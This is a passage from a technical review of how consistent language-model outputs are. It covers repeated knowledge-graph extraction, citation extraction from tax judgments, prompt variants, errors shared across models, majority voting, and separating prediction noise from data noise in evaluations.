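Giordano and Razniewski found that repeated extractions from GPT-4.1-mini were similar in size but differed in content. They call these small knowledge graphs miniGPTKBs. Each extraction started from one entity, either the Babylonian king Hammurabi, the sitcom character Sheldon Cooper or Germany's DAX 40 share index. It used the same layer-by-layer method as Hu and colleagues, but continued until no new entities were left. They prompted the model to stay on the topic and to return an empty list for anything it had no facts about.

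The table gives averages for named entities over ten runs per topic at temperature zero, with F1 calculated from the average Jaccard.

| Topic | Entities per run | Variation in size | Jaccard | F1 between runs | Near matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient Babylon | 1,670 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 58% |
| *The Big Bang Theory* | 163 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 61% |
| DAX 40 | 274 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 69% |

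The average embedding similarity was much higher, at 0.86 to 0.89. But runs on deliberately unrelated topics scored 0.44 on the same measure, so that is the effective baseline, rather than zero.

Giordano and Razniewski conclude that the extracted knowledge is "consistent but variably expressed". Judging by their figures, though, differences in wording seem to explain only a small part of the variation. The near-match figure is a share of each run's own entities, so it should be compared with F1 rather than Jaccard. For Babylon, allowing near matches raises the overlap only from about 50% to 58%. In one comparison, 1,060 entities from the first Babylon run had no exact match in the second, and only 152 of these (14%) had a near match.

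They also traced why 20 of the entities in the first run were missing from the second:

- Ten were missing because the second run never reached the entity that led to them.
- Five were present under another name, such as "Marduk" for "God Marduk".
- Three were missing because the second run had reached an entity that could lead to them but left out the necessary relation.
- Two were present, but the model had classified them as plain text and not as named entities.

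Most of the sampled differences were therefore real gaps. Half of them were the lost branches to which the layer-by-layer method is prone.

#### How often each triple appears

Counting the runs that contain each triple gives a clearer picture than an average.

| Found in at least | Babylon | *The Big Bang Theory* | DAX 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run | 53,320 | 4,631 | 5,999 |
| 2 runs | 20,859 | 1,925 | 2,976 |
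| 3 runs | 12,738 | 1,295 | 2,056 |
| 5 runs | 6,532 | 754 | 1,139 |
| 10 runs | 1,160 | 171 | 302 |

Between 50% and 61% of the distinct triples appeared in only one run, and 2% to 5% appeared in all ten. These counts imply an average Jaccard similarity for whole triples of about 0.22 for Babylon, 0.28 for the sitcom and 0.31 for the DAX 40. These values are lower than those for entities, because two triples match exactly only if all three of their parts match.

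The counts also show how much another run would add. In Babylon, 32,461 triples appeared in exactly one of the ten runs, so each run contained an average of 3,246 triples that the other nine lacked, or 28% of its output. Ten runs were therefore far from exhausting what the model could produce.

Stability also differed greatly between entities. One run returned 14 triples about Hammurabi and another returned 40, including all of those 14. Two runs returned the same seven triples about the Celestial Bull, while the other eight returned none. By contrast, eight runs returned the same ten triples about the goddess Ereshkigal (the paper's text gives seven runs, but its table shows eight).

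#### Changing one setting

Giordano and Razniewski then repeated the Babylon extraction with one setting changed at a time. They used ten starting entities, ten runs at temperature 1, ten languages, and six models with two runs each.

| What differed between runs | Entities per run | Variation in size | Jaccard | Near matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,670 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 58% |
| Starting entity | 1,683 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 58% |
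| Nothing, but at temperature 1 | 1,706 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 57% |
| Model | 1,122 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 50% |
| Language | 3,896 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 22% |
| Language, after translation into English | 3,896 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 28% |

The paper describes the extraction as highly robust to the starting entity and the temperature, meaning that changing them added no detectable variation to that already found between runs with identical settings. Two runs from different starting entities shared only a third of their entities, the same as two runs with identical settings. Without the identical runs for comparison, a reader might blame the starting entity for the low overlap, so every test of a changed setting needs identical repeats as a baseline.

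*TRIAGE* recommends lowering the temperature when extraction consistency is low, but for this task, going from 1 to 0 would have raised the Jaccard by only 0.01. The advice may work better for short extractions from a supplied text, where small differences have less chance to build up.

The model row covers only GPT-4.1-mini, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 70B, the three models that finished. Each model ran twice, which gives 15 pairs of runs. Three of those pairs compare a model with itself, so the agreement between different models is probably below 0.27.

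Language had by far the largest effect. The Turkish run produced 412 entities and the Italian one 11,759. Machine translation and a different embedding model added noise, so the low Jaccard similarity doesn't reflect only differences in knowledge.

#### Runs that never ended

The researchers stopped the Italian, German and French runs, which were still unfinished after 96 hours. A normal Babylon run took about three hours. The model kept producing longer versions of existing names, such as "government of Elam" and then "government of Elam during the Babylonian period", and each version counted as a new entity to ask about.

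Three of the six models also failed to finish in English. After 96 hours, Llama 4 Scout had produced 2.5 million triples and DeepSeek-R1 1.2 million, compared with about 12,000 in a complete run by GPT-4.1-mini. Teuken 7B repeatedly broke the output format.

These models returned Wikidata-style identifiers, such as Q768509, instead of names, and many of the identifiers were invented. Llama 4 Scout also went off topic to the Central Bank of Iraq, founded in 1947, and Teuken repeated a syllable at the end of a Babylonian king's name without stopping. The correct response to an unknown or irrelevant entity was an empty list, so these failures were partly guessing.

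Anyone repeating an open-ended extraction should set time and size limits before starting, and report how many runs reach either one. Leaving these runs out would make the extraction look more stable than it is.

#### Popular entities and shared items

Well-known entities were more stable. Giordano and Razniewski measured popularity by the number of statements about an entity in Wikidata. For Babylon, the Jaccard similarity was 0.22 for entities missing from Wikidata and 0.51 for the most popular quarter of those in Wikidata. The share of near matches rose from 49% to 72%. Part of this difference may come from wording, because an unusual version of a name is less likely to match a Wikidata entry.

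Keeping only what several runs share makes the result more stable. Giordano and Razniewski divided nine of the Babylon runs into three groups of three and kept the entities that all three runs in a group returned. Near matches between the resulting sets rose from 58% to 75%. But each set contained only 564 to 689 entities, about 38% as many as a single run.

For the published graphs, they used a looser rule, keeping every triple that appeared in at least three of the ten runs. This gave 12,738 triples for Babylon, slightly more than an average run. They chose the threshold by looking at the shape of the curve of triple counts, not by checking which triples were true.

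The study did not measure accuracy, so it can't show whether the shared triples were more accurate than the rest. An error repeated in every run would survive either rule. But the low Jaccard does limit the scores by the earlier formula. Under exact matching, the average Babylon run could score an F1 of at most about 0.80 for entities against any answer key.

### Two runs compared with two experts

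*From Judgments to Issues* compares the agreement between runs with the agreement between people, which gives a useful standard for judging variation. The pipeline used DeepSeek V3 to process about 330,000 Italian tax judgments, at roughly a third of a cent each. For every legal issue a court decided, the model recorded the question, the facts, the outcome and the citations the court relied on.

A filter then checks each citation against the judgment in up to three ways:

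1. It looks for the citation's text, ignoring capitals, spaces and punctuation.
2. It converts the citation to a standard legal identifier and looks for the same identifier among the citations in the judgment.
3. It looks for the document's number, with the year within 100 characters of it.

One match is enough to keep a citation. General legal principles, such as proportionality, have no number or identifier, so the filter keeps them only if they appear both in the judgment and on a list of 182 principles compiled by two tax-law experts.

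The experts checked the filter on 50 judgments. They marked 31 of the model's 264 citations (11.7%) as hallucinated. The filter removed 29 of these, along with seven valid citations, which left two hallucinations among the remaining 228 citations (0.9%). Both named the wrong court for a decision whose number and year happened to appear in the judgment.

Principles accounted for 20 of the 31 items counted as fabricated. Twelve of these principles were phrases that appear in the judgment but aren't recognized principles, so they were misclassified, not fabricated. Without them, the fabrication rate before filtering was 7.2%.

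To measure run-to-run variation, the researchers processed the same 50 judgments again with the same prompts, model version and random seed, at temperature zero. An expert matched the issues from the two runs by content and then compared the citations within each matched issue. The table gives F1 in percent.

| Comparison | Issues | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs of the model | 78.3 | 73.2 |
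| Two experts | 88.1 | 97.1 |
| The model and either expert | 72.7–83.6 | 73.8–74.8 |

The two runs produced 78 and 83 issues and shared 63 of them, a Jaccard similarity of 0.64. They divided 30 of the 50 judgments into exactly the same issues, so all the differences in issues came from the other 20. For seven of the 63 shared issues, the runs had no citation in common.

Repeated runs of the model agreed with each other about as well as they agreed with the experts. A single comparison with an expert would therefore mix lasting differences of judgement with differences that might disappear on another run, and only repeating the extraction can separate the two.

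The gap of 24 percentage points on citations is partly due to the researchers comparing the two runs before filtering, so fabrications that differed between runs lowered the agreement. The filter removed 14% of the citations in the main run. If it removed the same proportion from both runs, and no removed citation appeared in both, F1 would rise to about 85%, still well below the experts' 97.1%.

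It was also easier for the experts to agree. Both listed citations for the same wording of each issue, taken from the model, whereas the model worded the issues anew in each run. Differently worded versions of an issue can call for different citations. The agreement between experts is also based on only 20 judgments. The results support the conclusion that the model varied more than the experts did, but the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

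### Ten reports from the same request

Agreement can fall much further when a system also chooses its own sources. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) sent the same open-ended cybersecurity question ten times in April 2026 to Google's deep research system, which searches the web on its own and writes a long report with citations. The typical report contained 5,292 words, 162 distinct entities and 79 web addresses.

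| What the reports had in common | Median Jaccard |
|---|---|
| Entities | 0.12 |
| Cited web addresses | just over 0.01 |
| An entity together with the address cited for it | 0.007 |

A Jaccard similarity of 0.12 between two reports means that about one in five of the entities in each report also appear in the other. The typical pair of reports shared only four of 678 combinations of entity and source.

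Agreement was highest for governments and known hacking groups, which come from fairly short lists, and close to zero for security products, software targets and attack techniques. A single average would hide this difference, so agreement is worth reporting separately for each kind of entity.

Pykälä and Kaski also plotted discovery curves, which show how many distinct items have appeared after a given number of runs, averaged over random orders of the runs. A curve that levels off suggests that further runs would find little more. After ten reports, most of the curves were still rising in nearly a straight line, except those for hacking groups and geopolitical actors.

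These figures don't measure error, because many different selections of products and techniques could answer an open-ended question well, and two different web pages can support the same claim. The study covers one system and one question, and its design can't separate differences in the pages retrieved from differences in what the system wrote about them.

Other language models extracted the entities from the reports and merged variant names, and nobody fully audited their work. The measured disagreement therefore includes variation from these models. To estimate how much, a researcher could run the entity extraction several times on one saved report and calculate the Jaccard similarity between the runs.

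## Changing the prompt and the model to find errors that repeat

Repeating a request exposes only the errors that change from run to run. In the made-up example of ten runs, the false axiom Document under Organisation appeared every time, as did the correct axiom Person under Agent. To separate such stable errors from correct items without an answer key, a tester can change something that should not affect the answer, such as the model or the wording of the prompt, and see which items disappear.

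### Stable errors in larger and newer models

Tan and colleagues found that larger models made no fewer stable errors. They also tested detectors that use signals other than disagreement. Each score below is the probability that a detector rates a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ranges cover four models and two question sets.

| What the detector uses | Errors that vary | Stable errors |
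|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probabilities of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| The model's own verdict on its answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| A classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, plus a second model's internal state | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Every detector did worse on stable errors. The trained classifiers held up best, but they need answers already marked as right or wrong, and access to the model's internals, which hosted services rarely give.

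Newer evidence supports the same conclusion. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed answers that 53 graduate students collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 40 of the 50 samples in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases, and 36% of those answers were wrong. The smaller model was also slightly more accurate overall, so the larger model's greater consistency did not come with greater accuracy.

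The students wrote their own prompts, so the data also shows whether errors recurred when the wording changed. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who tried them. This is a weak test because, on average, only two or three students ran each question with each model. A smaller check of three Claude models found similar overconfidence in the most capable one, Opus 4.7.

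Agreement predicted correctness better on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, than on GPQA. Its rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME and 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA. This is probably partly because random answers often match on a four-option question but almost never match when they are three-digit numbers. By the same logic, agreement should be better evidence of correctness for extracted amounts and codes than for classes that a model chooses from a short list.

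In medicine, more consistent models may even be more prone to certain errors. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) compared how uniformly models applied the same concept across related prompts. The more uniform models were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, even after adjusting for benchmark scores.

### Identifiers that models have rarely seen

It is possible to predict which biomedical terms a model will link to the wrong identifier. *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B by asking for the identifier of every term in two vocabularies. One was the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), with 18,988 terms for signs of disease, such as ataxia (HP:0001251). The other was the part of the Gene Ontology (GO) that covers cell components, with 4,023 terms.

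| | HPO | GO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct identifiers, GPT-4o | 8.8% | 17.8% |
| Correct identifiers, Llama 3.1 405B | 9.3% | 16.7% |
| Terms that no disease or protein annotation uses | 40.4% | 54.4% |
| Correct identifiers among those unused terms | 0.3% | 0.4% |

These figures imply that the models were right on about 15% of the HPO terms in use and 36% to 39% of the GO terms in use. The best predictors of success were how often databases use a term and how often its identifier appears in biomedical papers. A term's length and depth in the hierarchy mattered little. Identifiers that begin with three zeros were also easier for both models in HPO, but the zeros made almost no difference in GO.

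Hier and colleagues conclude that the failures come from limited exposure in training, not chance. Their counts are only a stand-in for what the training data contained, but the pattern held for both models and both vocabularies. This pattern seems to conflict with the SNOMED CT study by Born and colleagues, where models invented codes for common and rare terms alike. But that study took its terms from hospital notes, so it included few unused terms, and it measured whether models invented codes rather than whether their codes were correct.

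Knowing which terms a model gets wrong is not enough to tell whether it repeats the same errors. A model that has never seen an identifier may write a different wrong one each time, in which case repeating the question would expose the error. It may also return the identifier of a better-known term every time. In both cases, the correct identifier has to be looked up, because rewording the question can't supply one that the model never learned.

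### Designing prompt variants

A useful variant changes the prompt without changing which output would be correct. The table gives examples for the task with five classes.

| What changes | Example | How the meaning can slip |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Give the axioms that hold" or "Which axioms hold?" | "Give the main axioms" asks for fewer items |
| Order | Document first in the list instead of last | The order may carry information, as in the steps of a process |
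| Format | Plain lines or JSON | A schema may have no place for one type of axiom |
| Example | A different sample axiom of the same type | A new type of axiom in the example invites more of that type |
| Names | Organization for Organisation | Company is a narrower class than Organisation |

Changing the language is a poor way to find errors that repeat, because Giordano and Razniewski's runs in different languages shared almost no entities, even after translation.

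One way to check that variants have the same meaning is to give them to two people who have not seen the model's output and ask them to write down what a correct output would contain. If their lists differ between variants, the variants are different tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote variants of easy questions by hand. When they audited the 251 groups of questions that people had found easy, they removed 115 because of ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers, grading problems or variants that had drifted from the original task.

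Changing one factor at a time can miss errors that depend on two. Suppose a tester runs each of four prompts ten times and counts how often Document under Organisation appears (the counts are made up):

| | Plain lines | JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Original order of classes | 10 | 9 |
| Reversed order of classes | 10 | 2 |

The axiom's fragility shows only when the order and the format change together. Changing only the order gives 10 and changing only the format gives 9, so separate tests would make the axiom look stable. The combined test does not show which answer is right, because a correct axiom can also disappear under an awkward prompt, so the item still has to be checked by a person or against a source.

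Testing every combination of three factors with two versions each takes eight prompts, and five factors take 32. Four prompts are enough to include every pairing of versions for any two of three factors: 1-1-1, 1-2-2, 2-1-2 and 2-2-1, where the digits are the versions of wording, order and format. However, with only these four prompts, the effect of one factor cannot be distinguished from the joint effect of the other two. With many factors, it is simpler to choose a version of each at random for every run.

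A prompt's effect on one model is weak evidence about its effect on another. In *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs*, Jourlin (2026) extracted relations from Wikipedia passages with open models. A more detailed prompt, together with more lenient matching, raised the F1 of Google's Gemma 4 from 0.04 to 0.70. The same two changes shifted the F1 of three other models by at most 0.011. Gemma had scored so low at first because 98% of its outputs did not parse. The other models had fewer parsing failures or none.

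As with any changed setting, each prompt needs several runs. Too few runs make a model seem more consistent than it is: an item that appears in 70% of runs will appear in all of three runs about a third of the time. Nowak (2025), in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*, worked out how to divide a fixed number of calls between different inputs and repeats of each. The quantity to estimate is how often a model departs from its own most common answer to a yes/no question. With m inputs and n calls for each, the expected squared error is at most

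1/(8m) + 1/(πn) + 1/(2mn)

For 400 calls, this limit is lowest with 12 or 13 inputs and about 32 calls for each. The second term assumes the worst case, in which every answer is a coin toss. If most answers are stable, it is better to use more inputs and fewer repeats.

### Prompt multiplicity

Changing the prompt can alter many individual answers while leaving the overall score almost unchanged. Ganesh and colleagues measured this on 16 models and eight benchmarks of factual multiple-choice questions. They define ambiguity as the share of questions for which at least two prompt variants produce different answers. On Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, they shuffled the order of the answer options:

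| Model | Accuracy | Standard deviation across prompts | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 34.8% | 0.42 points | 60.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 34.6% | 0.23 points | 31.0% |

The two models are almost equally accurate and both scores are very stable, but Llama 2 changed its answer to three questions in five, twice as many as Llama 3. Its score stayed level because about as many answers turned from wrong to right as from right to wrong. As with repeated runs, a steady F1 across prompts is no evidence that the prompts return the same items.

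Ambiguity has drawbacks as a measure. A question counts as ambiguous if even one prompt variant gives a deviating result, so the figure can only rise as a tester adds variants, and studies with different numbers of variants are not comparable. On TruthfulQA, which collects popular misconceptions, the largest model of each of the six families had an ambiguity of 17% to 23%, compared with 31% to 61% on Med-HALT. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that errors on TruthfulQA are mostly persistent and those on Med-HALT mostly random. However, they shuffled the answer options on Med-HALT and the worked examples in the prompt on TruthfulQA, and shuffling the examples may simply disturb a model less. On a third benchmark they used automatic paraphrases and did not check whether the meaning stayed the same.

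They also tested whether four common hallucination detectors respond to correctness or to consistency. Across three benchmarks, the average detector scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of 12 tests, but between correct and incorrect answers in only 6. A low hallucination score from such a tool may therefore mean only that the model would give the same answer again.

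Supplying retrieved documents made more answers consistently correct, but it also turned some persistent errors into random ones. Rephrasing the question changed which documents the search found, and the answer changed with them. A tester can find the source of such changes by running a reworded prompt twice, once with the original retrieved passages and once with a new search.

### Humanity's First Exam

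The newest models in that study belong to the Llama 3 family. *Humanity's First Exam* tested 18 current models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that rename things, reorder clauses or alter the layout. The correct answer may differ between variants, so they are more like different inputs than rewordings of the same question.

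Kelly and colleagues collected six answers to each question and grouped the questions into families of four. The strictest score is the probability that four answers per question, drawn at random from the six, are correct for every question in the family, 16 answers in all. A model with five right answers out of six scores one third on that question, because only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four answers leave out the wrong one. The family's score is the product of its four question scores.

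The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the strict score. If their errors had fallen at random, 16 correct answers in a row would have had a probability of only about 60%. The actual figure is higher because the errors cluster on a few questions. The published scores allow a rough division of the questions by what happens in four tries:

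| Model | Right every time | Mixed | Wrong every time | Strict family score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.5% | 0.4% | 2.1% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 95.8% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 95.6% | 2.3% | 2.1% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.5% | 3.8% | 4.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 52.6% | 31.0% | 16.4% | 18.6% |

Almost all of the errors that GPT-6.2 Astra still makes are ones it makes every time, so repeating the questions would reveal very few of them. For the weakest model, repetition would expose about two thirds of the questions it can get wrong. (Refusals and unfinished answers count as wrong, which mainly affects the Claude models.)

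Asking variants of a question exposed many more errors than repeating the same question. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error had errors on just one of the four questions, and the model answered the other three correctly on all six tries. Adding a second model helped less, because different models tended to fail on the same variant. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, with 78 wrong answers out of 108. The other three questions got 11 wrong answers in total.

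These rates do not apply directly to extraction. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so errors are more frequent than in everyday use. Images appear in 58% of the questions, and misperceiving them caused 73% of the wrong answers. On the text-only families, the nine best models' strict scores were 83% to 97%. Text tasks also gained more from reasoning effort. On mathematical and rule-following questions, Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score was 55.1% at low effort and 97.5% at high effort, so effort is another setting worth varying.

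### What a second model adds

Tan and colleagues report the most encouraging figure for using a second model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a stable error. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They compared 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another, using the questions that both models in a pair answered incorrectly. On the first leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On the second, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

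The two results answer different questions. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025), which used several models to label speeches, separates two measures:

- **Error Jaccard:** the items that both models get wrong, divided by the items that either gets wrong.
- **Same-wrong rate:** of the items that both get wrong, the share to which they give the same wrong label.

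A second model fails to expose an error only if it is also wrong and gives the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues measured the second of these conditions. If the second model is wrong on 30% of the first model's errors and gives the same answer in 60% of those cases, 18% of the first model's errors stay hidden. The 9.6% figure covers only cases that meet both conditions and in which the second model's error is also stable. It comes from one pair of models answering without fixed options.

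The choice of second model affects how many errors the two models share. Kim, Garg and colleagues found more matching errors between models from the same company or with the same architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Some similarities were impossible to foresee. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection.

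Different models also make correlated errors in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas the correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

#### How correlation hides errors

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the shared rate is

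p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If one model accepts 10% of false claims, another accepts 5%, and their errors are independent, both would accept 0.5% of false claims, and the weaker model would reject 90% of those the better one accepts. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both would accept 2.5% of false claims, and the weaker model would reject only half of those the better one accepts.

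The formula also shows why using a model from another family may barely reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read true or false from the internal states of 15 open models, then compared the models in pairs. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but lowered the shared error rate only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, the shared error rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Differences in accuracy between individual pairs mattered more than family. A tester with a small labelled sample should therefore measure shared errors directly instead of assuming that models from different companies make different errors.

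Models in larger pools also share errors. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) ran 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. Every model failed the same 17 problems (5.2%), more than twice the 2.3% expected from the correlations between pairs of models. Voting, or any other method that selects one of the models' answers, will get those problems wrong, so its accuracy cannot exceed 94.8%. A few of the 17 might be errors in the answer key, which is another reason to have a person check any item on which every model disagrees with the key.

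#### Finding shared errors without a key

Asking about two statements that cannot both be true exposes some errors that models share. Gorbett and colleagues use pairs of claims such as 61 < 72 and 61 > 72, written out in words. If two models each accept both statements, they share at least one error, and a tester can detect it without knowing which statement is true. In the extraction example, a tester could ask separately whether every document is an organisation and whether no document is one. If any documents exist, accepting both is a mistake.

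The method misses errors where a model accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, because that looks the same as a correct verdict. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in text answers. The method therefore gives a minimum number of shared errors, and finding none does not show that the items are free of them.

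### Voting

Voting is a common way to combine runs, prompts or models. Suppose five voters judge whether an item is correct and the majority decides. If each voter is right with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

Voting strengthens whichever answer is already more likely, even if it is wrong. An item that each voter gets right 70% of the time comes out right 84% of the time, while one that each voter gets right 40% of the time comes out right only 32% of the time.

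The calculation applies to each item separately, so average accuracy can mislead. A model that is right 70% of the time overall may be right on every run for 70% of the items and wrong on every run for the rest. All five votes then agree on every item, and voting leaves accuracy at 70%.

#### Choosing a threshold

In an extraction, each run that returns an item can count as a vote for it, and the user chooses how many votes an item needs to be kept. Variants of a name need merging first, or the votes for one item will be divided among them.

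A made-up example shows the effect of the threshold. Of 100 correct items, 60 each appear in a run with probability 0.9, and the other 40 each appear with probability 0.4. Ten stable errors appear in every run, and 100 possible fabrications each appear with probability 0.1. The table gives the expected results of five independent runs.

| Items kept | Correct | Stable errors | Fabrications | Precision | Recall | F1 |
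|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run, no vote | 70 | 10 | 10 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| In at least 1 of 5 runs | 97 | 10 | 41 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| In at least 2 | 86 | 10 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| In at least 3 | 72 | 10 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| In at least 4 | 59 | 10 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| In all 5 | 36 | 10 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.36 | 0.49 |

Raising the threshold from one to three increases precision but lowers recall. Above three, both fall, because the fabrications are already gone and a stricter rule removes only correct items, leaving the ten stable errors as a growing share of the output. Requiring unanimity gives the same precision as a single run but only about half its recall. The best threshold depends on the mix of items, and finding it requires a manually checked sample.

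#### Votes that are not independent

Suppose that all five voters copy a single answer in 39% of cases and vote independently in the rest. If each voter is right about an item 70% of the time, this copying lowers the majority's accuracy from 84% to 78%. It lowers the accuracy of unanimous votes much more, from 98.6% to 76%.

The figure of 39% comes from a real panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to deciding whether a text supports a triple. The average correlation between two models' errors, φ, was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that k correlated votes are worth:

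k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For the nine models, this gives 2.18. Five models would give 1.95, and no number of models could give more than 1/φ, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent voters with the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

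Kohli chose many items on which people disagree and treated the majority answer of 100 annotators as correct. Some of the shared errors may therefore be defensible readings, and the panel's members might be more independent on a clearer task. Identical calls to one model, like the five in Duran and colleagues' panel, are probably less independent than Kohli's panel, because they also share that model's stable errors.

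#### Voting with local models

Jourlin tested voting with open models, but on questions that require combining several facts rather than on the extracted triples. The main test used 500 questions and two models, Microsoft's Phi-4 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| One answer from Phi-4 | 46.2% |
| Majority of three answers from Phi-4 | 48.2% |
| Majority of five answers from Phi-4 | 49.6% |
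| GPT-OSS takes over a random 45% of the questions | 52.4% |
| GPT-OSS takes over where fewer than four of Phi-4's five answers agree | 55.2% |

The gain from three votes is smaller than the uncertainty of about four points in each score. Disagreement was more useful for deciding when to consult another model. Choosing the questions by disagreement scored 2.8 points higher than choosing them at random. Someone running an extraction could also use disagreement to decide which items a person should check.

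Having more models vote did not help. Eight models voted on 181 questions that a smaller model had repeatedly failed, and judging by the reported scores, the majority was right on about 20 of them. GPT-OSS alone was right on 32. At least one of the eight models was right on 57, so the correct answer was often present but in the minority.

On the same 181 questions, GPT-OSS was right less often when at least four of its five answers agreed (21%) than when two or three did (31%). Jourlin calls this an agreement paradox. The selection of questions probably explains much of it, because it removed the easy ones, on which answers that agree are usually correct.

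Voting also left some variation between runs. Jourlin repeated the five-answer vote with GPT-OSS five times on the 181 questions, and the share of correct answers ranged from 18.8% (34 questions) to 26.5% (48 questions). GPT-OSS had scored 17.7% without voting, so the average gain was about four points, roughly half the gap between the best and worst repeats. The paper reports a gain of up to 23 points from voting on these questions, but that figure assumes a starting score of zero. The two-model method varied much less on the full set of 500 questions, scoring 55.2%, 54.6% and 55.2% in three repeats.

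## Deciding whether a small difference is real

Suppose a new prompt raises an extraction's F1 from 0.78 to 0.82 on 100 documents. The gain might vanish if the user ran both prompts again, because the model's answers vary between runs. It might also vanish on another 100 documents, if the first 100 happened to suit the new prompt. More runs on the same documents can rule out the first explanation but not the second.

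### Prediction noise and data noise

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates these two kinds of luck. Prediction noise is uncertainty from the model answering differently each time. Data noise is uncertainty from having tested on one sample of inputs and not another. By the law of total variance, the two add up:

total variance = variance of the average score between documents + average variance between runs on the same document

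The term for documents is the data noise, and the term for runs is the prediction noise.

Rerunning a model on the same documents can miss the uncertainty that comes from which documents were sampled. Suppose a steady model always gets the same half of all documents right, while an erratic model has an even chance of being right on each document in each run. On 100 random documents, both would score about 50%, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. If a tester repeated the run on the same documents, the erratic model's score would vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, but the steady model's would not change, despite having the same standard error.

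Error bars based only on reruns leave out data noise, the variation that comes from which documents were tested. They are enough if the tested documents are the only ones that matter, as when a hospital needs codes for one closed archive. But most users want to know how a system will perform on documents it has not yet seen.

Lowering the temperature may only replace prediction noise with data noise, as in the earlier true/false example, without reducing the total. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, Wang found about the same total noise at temperatures 0.8 and 0.2, but it was mostly prediction noise at 0.8 and mostly data noise at 0.2.

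### Comparing systems on the same documents

A paired comparison subtracts one system's score from the other's on each document and averages the differences. A hard document lowers both scores, so much of its effect cancels out. If A and B are the two systems' scores on a document, Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B), and the covariance is large when the same documents are hard for both systems.

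Wang illustrates the gain with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for typical pairs of models that solve about half the problems. A difference is significant at the usual 5% level if two equally good models would show a difference that large less than 5% of the time.

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 11 points |
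| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

A paired comparison needs no extra runs when both systems have already run on the same inputs. Meta's report on Llama 3 still gave unpaired confidence intervals of about ±7 points for HumanEval, too wide to separate many of the models it compared.

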